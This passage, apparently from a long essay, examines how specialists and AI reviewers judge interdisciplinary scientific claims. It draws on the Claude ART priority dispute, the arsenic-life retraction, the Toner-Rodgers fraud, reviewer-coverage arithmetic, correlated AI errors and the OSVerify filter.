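### Who could judge whether ART was new

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings. Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that they had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and that Mestre said they had shared key findings about the enzymes with it. Mestre also said they had identified the RNAs and the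 partner protein more than a year earlier. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that, by his account, they used the same 2022 measurements as Anthropic.

Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He suggests that either his information somehow reached the model during training or Anthropic's scientists put more knowledge and direction into the search than "autonomous discovery" implies. He considers the second more likely.

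Anthropic had checked for novelty in the usual ways. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes how the agent searched the scientific literature before filing its report. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, read the draft before publication and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". But neither a literature search nor a leading expert could reveal a result that existed only in a doctoral student's files. Mestre's group was best placed to recognise it, but Anthropic had no way of knowing that it should ask them. Now that the group has come forward, both it and Anthropic have a stake in the answer.

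An experiment cannot show who found the system first, because the viruses behave the same way whoever studied them first, but dated documents could. A neutral biologist could compare Mestre's drafts and analyses with Anthropic's report and decide whether they describe the same system. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) noted in mid-October that outsiders could not yet do this because Mestre's work remained unpublished. By convention, scientists give priority to the first group to publish, which would favour Anthropic, but Mestre's files would still be relevant to whether Claude found the system without help.

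Some evidence suggests that Claude did not need Mestre's work to see the repeats. Anthropic gave seven of its models the DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the question included the sequence, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. An experienced biologist would probably find them too if shown the right stretch of DNA, so the test doesn't explain how the agents came to look there. Zimmer reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and did not publish the exact prompts. Anthropic could address much of Mestre's second explanation by releasing the prompts and the complete logs. It could test the first by repeating the exercise with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the repeats.

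Several groups may also have been converging on the same kind of system. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, which it had found with a model trained only on DNA. This makes an independent discovery by Claude more believable, but it can't show whether this one was independent.

### What makes an experiment decisive

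Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895, when physicists had no theory of them and no known source to check a detector against. Within weeks, other laboratories were taking their own X-ray photographs, because they already had the equipment and the rays appeared whenever they switched it on. An image of the bones in a hand was enough to show that the apparatus was working.

René Blondlot's N-rays, announced in France in 1903, also seemed to appear on demand, but observers detected them by judging by eye whether a faint spark or screen had brightened. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that supposedly bent the rays. The reported measurements did not change. Wood could show that the measurements did not depend on N-rays without knowing what N-rays were or whether they existed. Like the four-hour error in Weber's data, his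 test removed the supposed cause, which made it possible to check whether the effect disappeared too.

An independent method can also break the regress if it is unlikely to fail in the same way. In August 2017, LIGO detected waves from two colliding neutron stars, and a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky 1.7 seconds later. Telescopes then found the fading light of the collision. Noise in LIGO's mirrors could not have produced the gamma rays or the light. The null results against Weber were less independent of one another, because most of the groups had copied the basic design of his cylinders.

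For ART, the easiest question to settle is whether the enzyme copies RNA into DNA. Many reverse transcriptases are known to work, so biologists can run one alongside the new enzyme to check the test. They can also change the few amino acids that such enzymes need for copying and see whether the activity stops. To learn whether the repeats matter to the virus, they could compare how well it multiplies with and without them. A negative result in a test for gene editing would be harder to interpret. The biologists might have chosen the wrong host or DNA target, or left out a component that the system needs, and no ART system is known to edit genes, so they couldn't use one to check the test.

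## Can a panel of specialists judge a claim that spans their fields?

Experiments to show what ART does could take months, and a journal editor usually has to decide on a paper before anyone outside the team has repeated the work. If the paper joins several fields, the editor generally asks one reviewer from each. A paper on a new drug for a blood disorder might go to a pharmacologist, a haematologist and a statistician. Each can find errors in one part of the argument, but the editor may not have asked anyone who can check the step from one part to the next.

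### Choosing reviewers to cover a claim

Large computer science conferences use software to match thousands of papers with reviewers. A simple program picks the reviewers whose publications are most similar to each paper. For a paper that is mostly machine learning with some genetics, it may pick three machine learning specialists and leave the genetics unchecked. *PeerReview4All* (2018), which proposes a fairer way to assign reviewers, recommends that the reviewers of a multidisciplinary paper also represent its different areas. It describes a 2013 method by Long and colleagues that counts how many of a paper's topics the assigned reviewers know.

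A finer measure of coverage allows for partial knowledge. Suppose reviewer r has a chance pᵣₜ of noticing an error in topic t, and an error has a chance wₜ of lying in that topic. The editor looks for the k reviewers with the highest

coverage = Σₜ wₜ × [1 − ∏ᵣ (1 − pᵣₜ)],

where the sum runs over the topics and the product over the reviewers. Each factor 1 − p is the chance that one reviewer misses the error, so the product is the chance that they all miss it, provided they work independently. Extra reviewers on the same topic add less and less. If each notices 70% of the errors in a topic, one reviewer catches 70%, two catch 91% and three catch 97%. The formula therefore favours spreading reviewers across topics.

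Testing every panel soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 candidates make about 166 million panels of three. A greedy algorithm instead adds one reviewer at a time, always the one who raises coverage the most. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that for quantities with diminishing returns, such as coverage, the greedy panel reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At each step, adding all k members of the best panel would close the gap between current and best coverage, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best coverage, which is about 30% for three reviewers and approaches 37% for large panels.

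This guarantee holds for one paper at a time, but a conference has to limit how many papers each reviewer takes. *PeerReview4All* points out that a greedy algorithm may then reduce the coverage of some papers to improve that of others, and can even leave a paper with no reviewer.

The guarantee also only compares a panel with the best one available, which may be poor. If nobody knows a topic, every p for it is zero, the product is 1, and the topic adds nothing to coverage no matter how many reviewers the editor recruits. If 40% of the possible errors lie in such a topic, no panel can catch more than 60% of the errors.

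### Errors in the connections

Suppose a claim has three parts, each from a different field, with one connection between the first and second parts and another between the second and third. It contains one error, which is equally likely to be in any of these five places. A specialist has a 70% chance of catching the error if it is in her own part and a 10% chance if it is in an adjoining connection.

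With one specialist per field, the panel catches 70% of the errors in each part. Each connection involves two specialists' fields, so together those specialists catch 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the errors there. Averaged over the three parts and two connections, the panel catches (3 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.19)/5, or about 50%, of the errors.

If the editor adds a second specialist in each field, the six reviewers catch 91% of the errors in each part, 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of those in each connection, and 68% of all errors. The editor could instead keep the original three specialists and add two people, each of whom has worked across one of the connections and catches 60% of the errors there. These five reviewers catch 1 − 0.9² × 0.4 = 68% of the errors in each connection and 69% of all errors.

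| Panel | Reviewers | Caught if all five places are equally likely | Caught if 70% of errors are in the connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist per field | 3 | 50% | 34% |
| Two specialists per field | 6 | 68% | 51% |
| One specialist per field and one person for each connection | 5 | 69% | 68% |

The last column is closer to Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, which was built from published findings, so most of the risk lay in combining them. In the example, it would take about nine specialists from the adjoining fields to catch as many errors in a connection as one person who has worked across it.

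The rates of 70% and 10% are illustrative and probably too high. Reviewers for the *BMJ* found about three of the nine major errors in each test paper. If specialists caught 30% of the errors in their own part and 5% in an adjoining connection, the three-person panel would catch about 22%.

Editors can't always find people who have worked across a connection, and for distant fields there may be almost none. An editor might instead ask the three specialists to explain their fields to one another before they judge the paper. If this raised each one's catch rate in an adjoining connection from 10% to 30%, the panel would catch 62% with no new members. Such conversations can teach an outsider a great deal. In 2006, the sociologist Harry Collins, who had spent three decades among gravitational-wave physicists, and one of the physicists each answered a set of questions about the field. Most of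 the physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were his. Collins had much longer to learn, though, than the few weeks reviewers have.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

The calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently of one another. If two specialists from one field always caught and missed the same errors, the six-person panel would catch only 50%, the same as the panel of three. A real panel would probably catch between 50% and 68%. Assignment software can help keep reviewers independent. *Reviewer assignment problem* (2023), a survey of such software, describes a program that avoids giving one paper to two reviewers from the same institution.

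There is some evidence that a second reviewer adds a lot. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that the criticisms two human reviewers made of the same paper overlapped by only about 3%. But the low overlap may also mean that a paper has many possible faults and each reviewer lists only a few.

When reviewers meet, deferring to each other can also weaken their judgment, especially of connections between fields. In *How Professors Think* (2009), a study of panels that award grants and fellowships in the social sciences and humanities, the sociologist Michèle Lamont found that panellists tended to defer to whoever came from the applicant's discipline. This is reasonable when a question lies within one field. When a claim connects two fields, each specialist may defer to the other, leaving nobody to judge the connection.

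Larger panels also raise more mistaken objections. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of reporting a fatal flaw in a sound paper. The chance that at least one does so is 27% for three reviewers, 41% for five and 47% for six. An editor who rejects a paper on any single objection would accept fewer flawed papers but reject many sound ones. The coverage formula covers only the errors a panel catches, so an editor who wants to limit both kinds of mistake has to judge whether each objection is right, which may again require knowledge of two fields.

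### Arsenic in place of phosphorus

In December 2010, the journal *Science* published a paper online by Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a NASA astrobiology fellow, and eleven co-authors about a bacterium from California's arsenic-rich Mono Lake. They claimed that the bacterium could grow with arsenic in place of phosphorus and built the arsenic into its DNA. Phosphorus links the units of DNA in every other known organism.

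The claim depended on at least three fields. A microbiologist could judge whether the bacterium grew without phosphorus, an analytical chemist could judge whether the DNA contained arsenic, and a chemist who studies DNA and RNA could judge whether such DNA would hold together in water.

*USA Today* obtained the journal's three reviews under the US Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in 2013. Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) quotes the opening of each, and all three are enthusiastic. The third reviewer thought the paper "just about publishable as is". But the second reviewer also asked the team to isolate the DNA and RNA and measure how much of the phosphorus the arsenic had replaced, in a passage quoted in *Arsenic life reviews leaked* on the blog hatewasabi. The team added a figure showing arsenic in purified DNA. They admitted that the sample still contained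 some phosphorus, but argued that the cells had too little to sustain themselves.

That argument combined microbiology with analytical chemistry, and critics attacked it within days. Sanders notes in *Why one biologist says it's not too late to retract* (2021) that the original paper's supplementary table listed 3.7 micromoles of phosphorus per litre in one batch of growth medium meant to have neither arsenic nor phosphorus. One of two teams that retested the bacterium in 2012 found that it needed only about 1.6 micromoles of phosphate per litre to grow, according to Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on 'arsenic life'* (2025). Wolfe-Simon's team had reported that the cells grew when given arsenate, a compound of arsenic, but did not grow without added arsenic or phosphorus. Critics suspected that the arsenate was contaminated with phosphate.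 The other 2012 team found that adding arsenate did not stimulate growth.

A second weak step lay between molecular biology and spectroscopy. A spectroscopist could confirm that X-ray measurements showed arsenic in a sample, but not that the sample was clean DNA. One of the eight critical comments that *Science* published in 2011 was that the team had not purified the DNA and RNA enough before taking the measurements. Both 2012 teams found at most traces of arsenic in the DNA.

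The gap in nucleic acid chemistry was of a different kind, because no reviewer seems to have been competent to judge that whole part of the claim. Bonds between arsenate and sugars break quickly in water. Fekry, Tipton and Gates (2011), in *Kinetic Consequences of Replacing the Internucleotide Phosphorus Atoms in DNA with Arsenic*, estimated that an arsenic link in DNA would have a half-life of about 0.06 seconds at room temperature. Unlike with NaCl3 under pressure, chemists had studied arsenate compounds in the relevant conditions, since the bacterium lives in water. A nucleic acid chemist would have had strong reason to doubt the claim before seeing any data.

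Such chemists were easy to find. In *Arsenic Bacteria 4*, Yong (2010) quotes Rudy Baum, then editor of *Chemical & Engineering News*, who believed that one reviewer familiar with nucleic acids would have kept the paper from being published in that form. The journalist Carl Zimmer said he had contacted a dozen of the best experts he could think of and that none of them had reviewed it. He published some of their objections in *Of Arsenic and Aliens* soon after the paper appeared.

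Baum may be too confident, since reviewers in the right field miss many errors and editors can overrule them. This paper's reviewers are anonymous, so critics have had to infer their fields from their reviews. Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who had called for a retraction for years, concludes that only the second reviewer was equipped to judge it. He also says the team added data and three authors after the first review, seemingly with little oversight. If he is right, even a panel with all the expertise needed to judge the first draft might have lacked some of what the published version required.

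*Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. Its editors had found no fraud, but they had widened their criteria to include papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions. In a blog post, they attributed the results to contamination and accepted that peer review and their own decisions had contributed to the mistake. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that Ariel Anbar, a co-author, objected that the team had answered the contamination argument in 2011, that the 2012 experiments did not faithfully reproduce the team's conditions, and that a dispute about how to interpret data does not justify retraction. Steven Benner, a chemist who had doubted the claim at NASA's original press conference, also opposed the retraction, according to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years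 of Controversy*. He thought the paper should remain as an example of how scientists correct wrong results.

Anbar's objection to the retraction has some force, but the case against the claim doesn't depend on the retraction. Two groups tested the bacterium directly and found that it needed phosphate. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* in 2010, asked why the authors had not since run the obvious experiments to answer their critics. Choosing reviewers better would probably have helped, because specialists who could judge each part of the claim existed in 2010, but it could not help in the same way with a claim outside everyone's knowledge.

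### An economics paper about a materials laboratory

A later paper had readers who were experts in one half of its subject. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about an AI tool that a large American company had supposedly given to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. He wrote that the company introduced the tool in a randomised order. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, patent filings rose by 39%, and the most able scientists benefited most.

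The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work, and it was well received at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the first serious doubts came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine learning teams at Amazon. According to Futurism, he also had experience in materials science. Elkan thought the tool was too good for the time when the company supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. He wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025, and they began to investigate.

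MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He told fellow students that he had used real company data and had faked only the data-use agreement. MIT has not published its evidence, because of student privacy law.

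An expert in materials could also have objected to the measurements. A writer with a background in the field described several problems in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Toner-Rodgers estimated how new each material was by comparing the positions of its atoms with those in known materials. He scored metals, polymers and other classes on one scale from 0 to 1, without explaining how an alloy's score could be compared with a polymer's. His measure of quality compared each material's properties with target values, but some properties vary over many powers of ten, and laboratories often care more about durability or cost. The company's scientists also had an unusual mix of specialities.

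In the coverage formula, the economists had a high p for the statistics and a p close to zero for the materials. A solid-state chemist might not have been enough either, because Elkan's main doubts were about what AI tools could do at the time and which companies had laboratories of that size. Judging those points requires knowing how AI, industry and materials connect, and Elkan could do so because he had worked in more than one of these fields.

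The comparison with arsenic life is imperfect, because no journal had accepted the paper. Toner-Rodgers claimed on his website that *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* had invited him to revise it, so its reviewers might still have found the problem. Economists could also have caught some of the warning signs on their own. Between two drafts in 2024, the number of research teams fell from 421 to 221, and the share of ideas from AI dropped from over three-quarters to 57%. The BS Detector's author, who admits to having the benefit of hindsight, also thought the results were suspiciously clean.

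A researcher at the University of Virginia asked Claude to write a deliberately absurd paper claiming that a neural network could recover how proteins fold from measurements of which genes are active in single cells. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) argues that a reader would need to know both deep learning and single-cell genomics to notice the problem. But a biologist who knew no deep learning could object that the amount of messenger RNA in a cell does not reveal how a protein folds, and a machine learning specialist could see that the theorem's proof skipped every important step. One specialist from each field would probably have been enough here, although no human reviewers tried it.

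Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) describes a proposal by researchers for two journals in different fields to review an interdisciplinary paper at the same time and publish it jointly. Under this proposal, an economics journal would have had to review Toner-Rodgers's paper alongside, for example, a materials journal. This would fill gaps in the review of a paper's individual parts, but it would do much less to check how those parts connect unless the two sets of reviewers talked to each other.

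### Review of interdisciplinary proposals

Arsenic life and the Toner-Rodgers paper were false claims that impressed readers. Reviewers from different fields may also each find a reason to object to a true claim. Journals rarely release data on rejected papers, so the best evidence on this comes from research funding.

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed 18,476 proposals submitted to one Australian Research Council programme over five years. They measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was by how evenly it was divided among the fields its applicants had assigned, and how far apart those fields were in the official classification. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding, even after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

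The result is consistent with the lower scores that Boudreau's experts gave to highly novel proposals, but it doesn't show that reviewers were wrong, because the researchers had no independent measure of the proposals' quality. Combining fields is difficult, so interdisciplinary proposals may be worse on average, or riskier.

Evidence from Britain suggests that funders may sometimes undervalue interdisciplinary work early on. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, studied 44,419 grants from the seven UK research councils and matched researchers whose grants spanned several fields with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers published papers with less impact in the short run but won more funding over a longer period. The study included only people who had already won grants, so it can't show how many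 good proposals the councils turned down.

### What collaborators take on trust

Specialists can also work on a claim together as a team, instead of judging it as a panel once it is finished. The philosopher John Hardwig described the main difficulty with such teams in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples was a physics experiment reported in a paper with 99 authors. No one person could have done all the work, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper.

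Hardwig starts from the usual view that someone knows a claim only if she has good reasons to believe it. In the physics experiment, no single author has all the reasons. If knowing the result requires having them all, nobody knows it, though it may be among the best-tested claims in the field. Hardwig thought this absurd. One alternative is that a person can know something through others, by having good reasons to believe that a colleague has good reasons. The other is that the team as a whole knows the result, although none of its members does. Either way, a scientist depends on evidence she has not examined and may not be able to understand.

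In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that this dependence requires the colleague to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and to recognise the limits of her own knowledge. The others usually can't confirm these qualities by checking her results, because they lack her expertise.

The physicist Paul Davies, a co-author of the arsenic paper, is an extreme example. Sanders (2025), in *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good*, quotes Davies as saying that he gave up chemistry at 16 and knew about arsenic only from Agatha Christie's novels. Sanders thinks the authority of the senior authors made it hard for the editors to doubt the data. If so, the editors may have counted Davies's name as support for chemistry he could not judge. Although the paper had twelve authors, far fewer had examined any one part of it.

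Hardwig may make collaborators sound more helpless than they are. The philosopher Susann Wagenknecht, who observed scientists at work, argued in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014) that a scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to assess his contribution, and translucent if she could assess it but relies on him anyway. Much of the dependence in science is translucent. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists evidence that a novice can use without understanding the subject, including an expert's past record, the opinions of other experts, and signs of bias.

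### When a collaborator is a machine

When an AI system contributes a calculation or hypothesis, its human collaborators are in the position Hardwig described, though some of his four requirements apply to the system better than others.

His requirement of honesty rests partly on motives and penalties. Colleagues can reasonably trust a chemist partly because she would risk her career by inventing data. An AI system has no career to lose. Its developer has a reputation, but did not produce the particular result and may not be able to explain it. Penalties are an imperfect safeguard for people too, as the Toner-Rodgers case suggests.

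A machine's competence is in some ways easier to establish than a human colleague's, because researchers can test it on thousands of problems and so build the track record that Goldman recommends. But that record is only useful for similar problems, as the tests of machine-learned potentials showed, and it is likely to be thinnest where a claim goes beyond what people know.

Colleagues can also check how carefully a machine worked. A program can save every step it takes, and they can run it again, whereas nobody can replay a postdoctoral researcher's year in the laboratory. But saved steps turn opaque dependence into translucent dependence only if someone on the team can follow them. In the Kosmos study, experts could repeat the data analyses but could judge only whether the interpretations were reasonable.

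AI systems currently seem weakest at recognizing the limits of what they know. In SciPredict, scientists could tell fairly well which experiments they were able to predict, while the AI models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A human collaborator who says "ask a statistician about this" tells the team where to look for an error. When a system sounds equally sure about everything, its collaborators have to guess which statements to check.

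This matters most when the machine's contribution is the connection itself, as with the drug and disease pairs that Sourati and Evans's program proposes. In an all-human team, the biologist and the chemist have usually discussed how their parts fit together, and at least one has reason to think they do. When a program proposes the link, each can vouch for their own part, but the link depends on the program. In the five-place example, the two would catch about 19% of the errors in the link. They could treat the link as an unreviewed claim and look for someone who has worked across both fields.

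The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, does not allow AI systems as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. It holds the human authors responsible for material that AI helped to produce. A chemist who signs such a paper is therefore accountable for its link to biology, though she may be no better able to check it than Davies was to check the chemistry of arsenic.

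## Can AI systems stand in for the missing expert?

An editor who cannot find anyone who has worked across two fields could turn to a large language model, which has probably been trained on more papers from both fields than any person could read. The model might criticise the claim itself, as a reviewer would, or help a non-expert judge it better than they would alone. AI researchers call the second use scalable oversight, because it aims to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided.

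### How AI reviews compare with human ones

Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the official ones the journals had published. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could read the originally submitted manuscript, open its code and search the web apart from the publishers' sites, where it might have found the final paper or its reviews. It then wrote up to five criticisms.

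The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, which 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading. The graders decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 36.2% for its lowest-rated. Claude Opus 4.5 (53.1%) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (50.2%) did about as well as the top-rated human reviewers.

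Graders judged 92.3% of the best human's criticisms to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI models. The models still scored well overall because their correct criticisms more often dealt with important problems. Being limited to five criticisms may also have helped them, since human reviewers wrote as many as they liked and often included small points. But when the researchers let a newer model, GPT-5.4, list up to 15, its share of good criticisms did not fall, at least according to an AI grader.

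A reviewer can score well on this measure and still miss most of what is wrong with a paper. In an automated version of the test, the best of twelve models raised only 39% of the well-founded criticisms that human reviewers had made. Newer models were not clearly better. Claude Opus 4.7 had about the same combined score as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 under the same limit of five criticisms.

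The models did best at time-consuming checks. GPT-5.2 opened the code behind one physics paper and found that the formula in the text did not clearly match the algorithm. The scientist who graded that review admired this and admitted rarely reading code because it takes too long.

The graders most often complained that the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions. GPT-5.2 criticized a CERN particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The grader agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the collaboration normally keeps them internal. Models also overlooked parts of papers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction.

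Much of what a missing expert would supply is knowledge of a field's conventions. For example, a reviewer of the arsenic paper needed to know how thoroughly chemists purify DNA before they test it for arsenic. A model can learn such a standard if people have written it down, but a new combination of fields may not have a shared standard yet.

The study cannot show how well AI reviewers would assess a claim outside everyone's knowledge. The researchers included a paper only if they had recruited a scientist from its subfield to grade the reviews. Without such a scientist, nobody could have told them that the comment about CERN was irrelevant. Every paper had also passed peer review, so the study gives no estimate of how often the models would accept a false claim. Even matched experts sometimes disagreed when two of them graded the same criticism, agreeing on its correctness 86% of the time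 and on its significance only 60% of the time.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two humans. The researchers then used the 53 papers that had three AI reviews and three human reviews to estimate what feedback an author would receive from different panels of three.

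| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one member | Raised by only one member, and correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The AI panel's totals are lower partly because each review was limited to five criticisms. But only about a quarter of its criticisms were raised by just one member, compared with 45% for the human panel. The author lost no useful points when an AI replaced one human reviewer, but lost more than half of them when AIs replaced all three.

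Two good reviewers should both notice an obvious mistake, but AI models can also agree because they make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

The problem seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for how often accurate models agree on the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were accurate overall or came from the same developer.

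The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate for forecasts. Suppose every forecaster's errors are about the same size and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging n forecasts then reduces the error by as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. With r = 0.2, three human forecasters are worth 2.1 independent forecasters. With r = 0.77, three models are worth 1.2, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1/0.77, or 1.3. Judging a scientific claim is a different task from forecasting, and some of these models are old, so the exact figures may not carry over to AI reviewers.

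Shared errors do the most harm when no human can catch them. In an established field, a specialist can catch some of the errors that all the models miss and show the editor what kinds to expect. If a claim lies outside everyone's knowledge, no specialist can do this, and agreement among three models would look like strong evidence even though it would be little more reliable than one model's opinion.

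AI models are trained on much the same literature, so they might also all reject a correct claim that contradicts it, as many crystallographers did with quasicrystals.

### Judging ideas that nobody has tested

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried AI judges on untested hypotheses. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research questions from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then sent each preprint's authors five proposals. In total, 6,749 scientists rated the proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt them.

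The researchers gave three AI models the same rating instructions. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, so each model accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. All three rated most hypotheses somewhat above the middle of the scale, which would give an editor little help in telling them apart. Encouraging the models to use extreme marks made little difference.

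Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' own ratings. For 67% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had thought more probable, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, two human reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time. A model can therefore learn a field's taste, but only if the field has enough experts to supply thousands of ratings.

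The survey doesn't show which judges were right, because nobody tested the hypotheses. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own. An AI judge's low correlation with the scientists is therefore a sign of poor judgment only to the extent that the scientists judged well. The three AI judges also date from 2025.

Bao and colleagues also found that scientists proposed few null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no difference, and that every model proposed fewer. This could matter for reviewing, because the best response to a surprising claim is often that the effect does not exist. But the models were proposing hypotheses, not reviewing them, so the result does not show that they are reluctant to reject someone else's claim, and the AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues tended to be too harsh.

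One likely cause of the shortage is that scientists seldom publish failed experiments, so models cannot learn from them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make a similar point about chemistry, where experienced researchers know which recipes do not work even though nobody has published this. They cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make compounds. The model then chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did. Models can therefore learn some of an expert's unwritten knowledge, but only if somebody has recorded the failed attempts, and there are none to record for a class of compounds that nobody has tried to make.

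Bisht and colleagues also doubt that an AI critic adds much to an AI system that proposes hypotheses. They argue that a critic can only choose among ideas the underlying model has already produced, and they report that 12 leading models from four companies converged on similar hypotheses. This is a good reason to expect few new ideas from a critic, but a weaker reason to think it cannot find errors, because a model may recognise a mistake it missed while writing.

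### Saving the experts' time

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this ability to filter AI-generated mathematics. They assumed that an AI system produces more solutions than experts can read, and that few are correct. Their filter, OSVerify, is meant to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

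Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, R the share of wrong solutions that the filter rejects, and F the share of correct solutions that it rejects by mistake. For each correct solution that gets through, the experts must read an average of

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / [p × (1 − F)]

solutions. If 2% of the solutions are correct, experts without a filter would read 50 for each correct one. With F at 5%, they would read 34 if the filter rejected 36% of the wrong solutions and 23 if it rejected 58%. Nie and colleagues measured these two rejection rates on research-level problems, the lower one for a simple vote and the higher one for OSVerify.

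In the simple vote, one model judges the whole solution many times, and the filter counts its votes to reject. Extra votes soon stop helping because they only measure the same model's judgment more precisely. OSVerify divides the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer splits the solution into halves and then quarters, and lists possible errors in the whole and in each piece. The validator checks each alleged error separately, with the full solution in view, and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the result. It repeats each check several times, and the filter rejects the solution if the validator confirms any alleged error often enough.

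The method relies on the idea that checking an alleged error is easier than finding one. When the model judged whole solutions to research-level problems, it rated a wrong solution as more doubtful than a correct one in 68% of comparisons (d′ of about 0.7). The corresponding figure was 90% (d′ of about 1.8) when it judged specific alleged errors.

Across three sets of problems, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting did, at the same limit on false rejections. Training the validator raised the reduction to 57%. The main results probably overstate the filter's performance slightly, because Nie and colleagues chose its threshold using the same problems they tested it on.

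OSVerify also found errors in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the errors, though the main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify found a mistake in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake. These cases suggest that AI reviewers can find errors that other AI systems overlook if they search more systematically.

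Each of these successes depended on a mathematician who could confirm it. OSVerify also needs known correct solutions to set its threshold, and Nie and colleagues tested it only in mathematics, where an error usually lies in a particular step. The filter can reduce the number of claims to review, but someone still has to be able to judge the ones that pass.

Splitting a claim into specific objections could still help. An editor might find nobody able to judge whether a bacterium can build its DNA with arsenic, but many people could check whether the growth medium contained enough phosphate to feed it. The filter would first have to produce that objection, which is hard if the literature it was trained on lacks the relevant knowledge.

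### Debate before a judge who knows less

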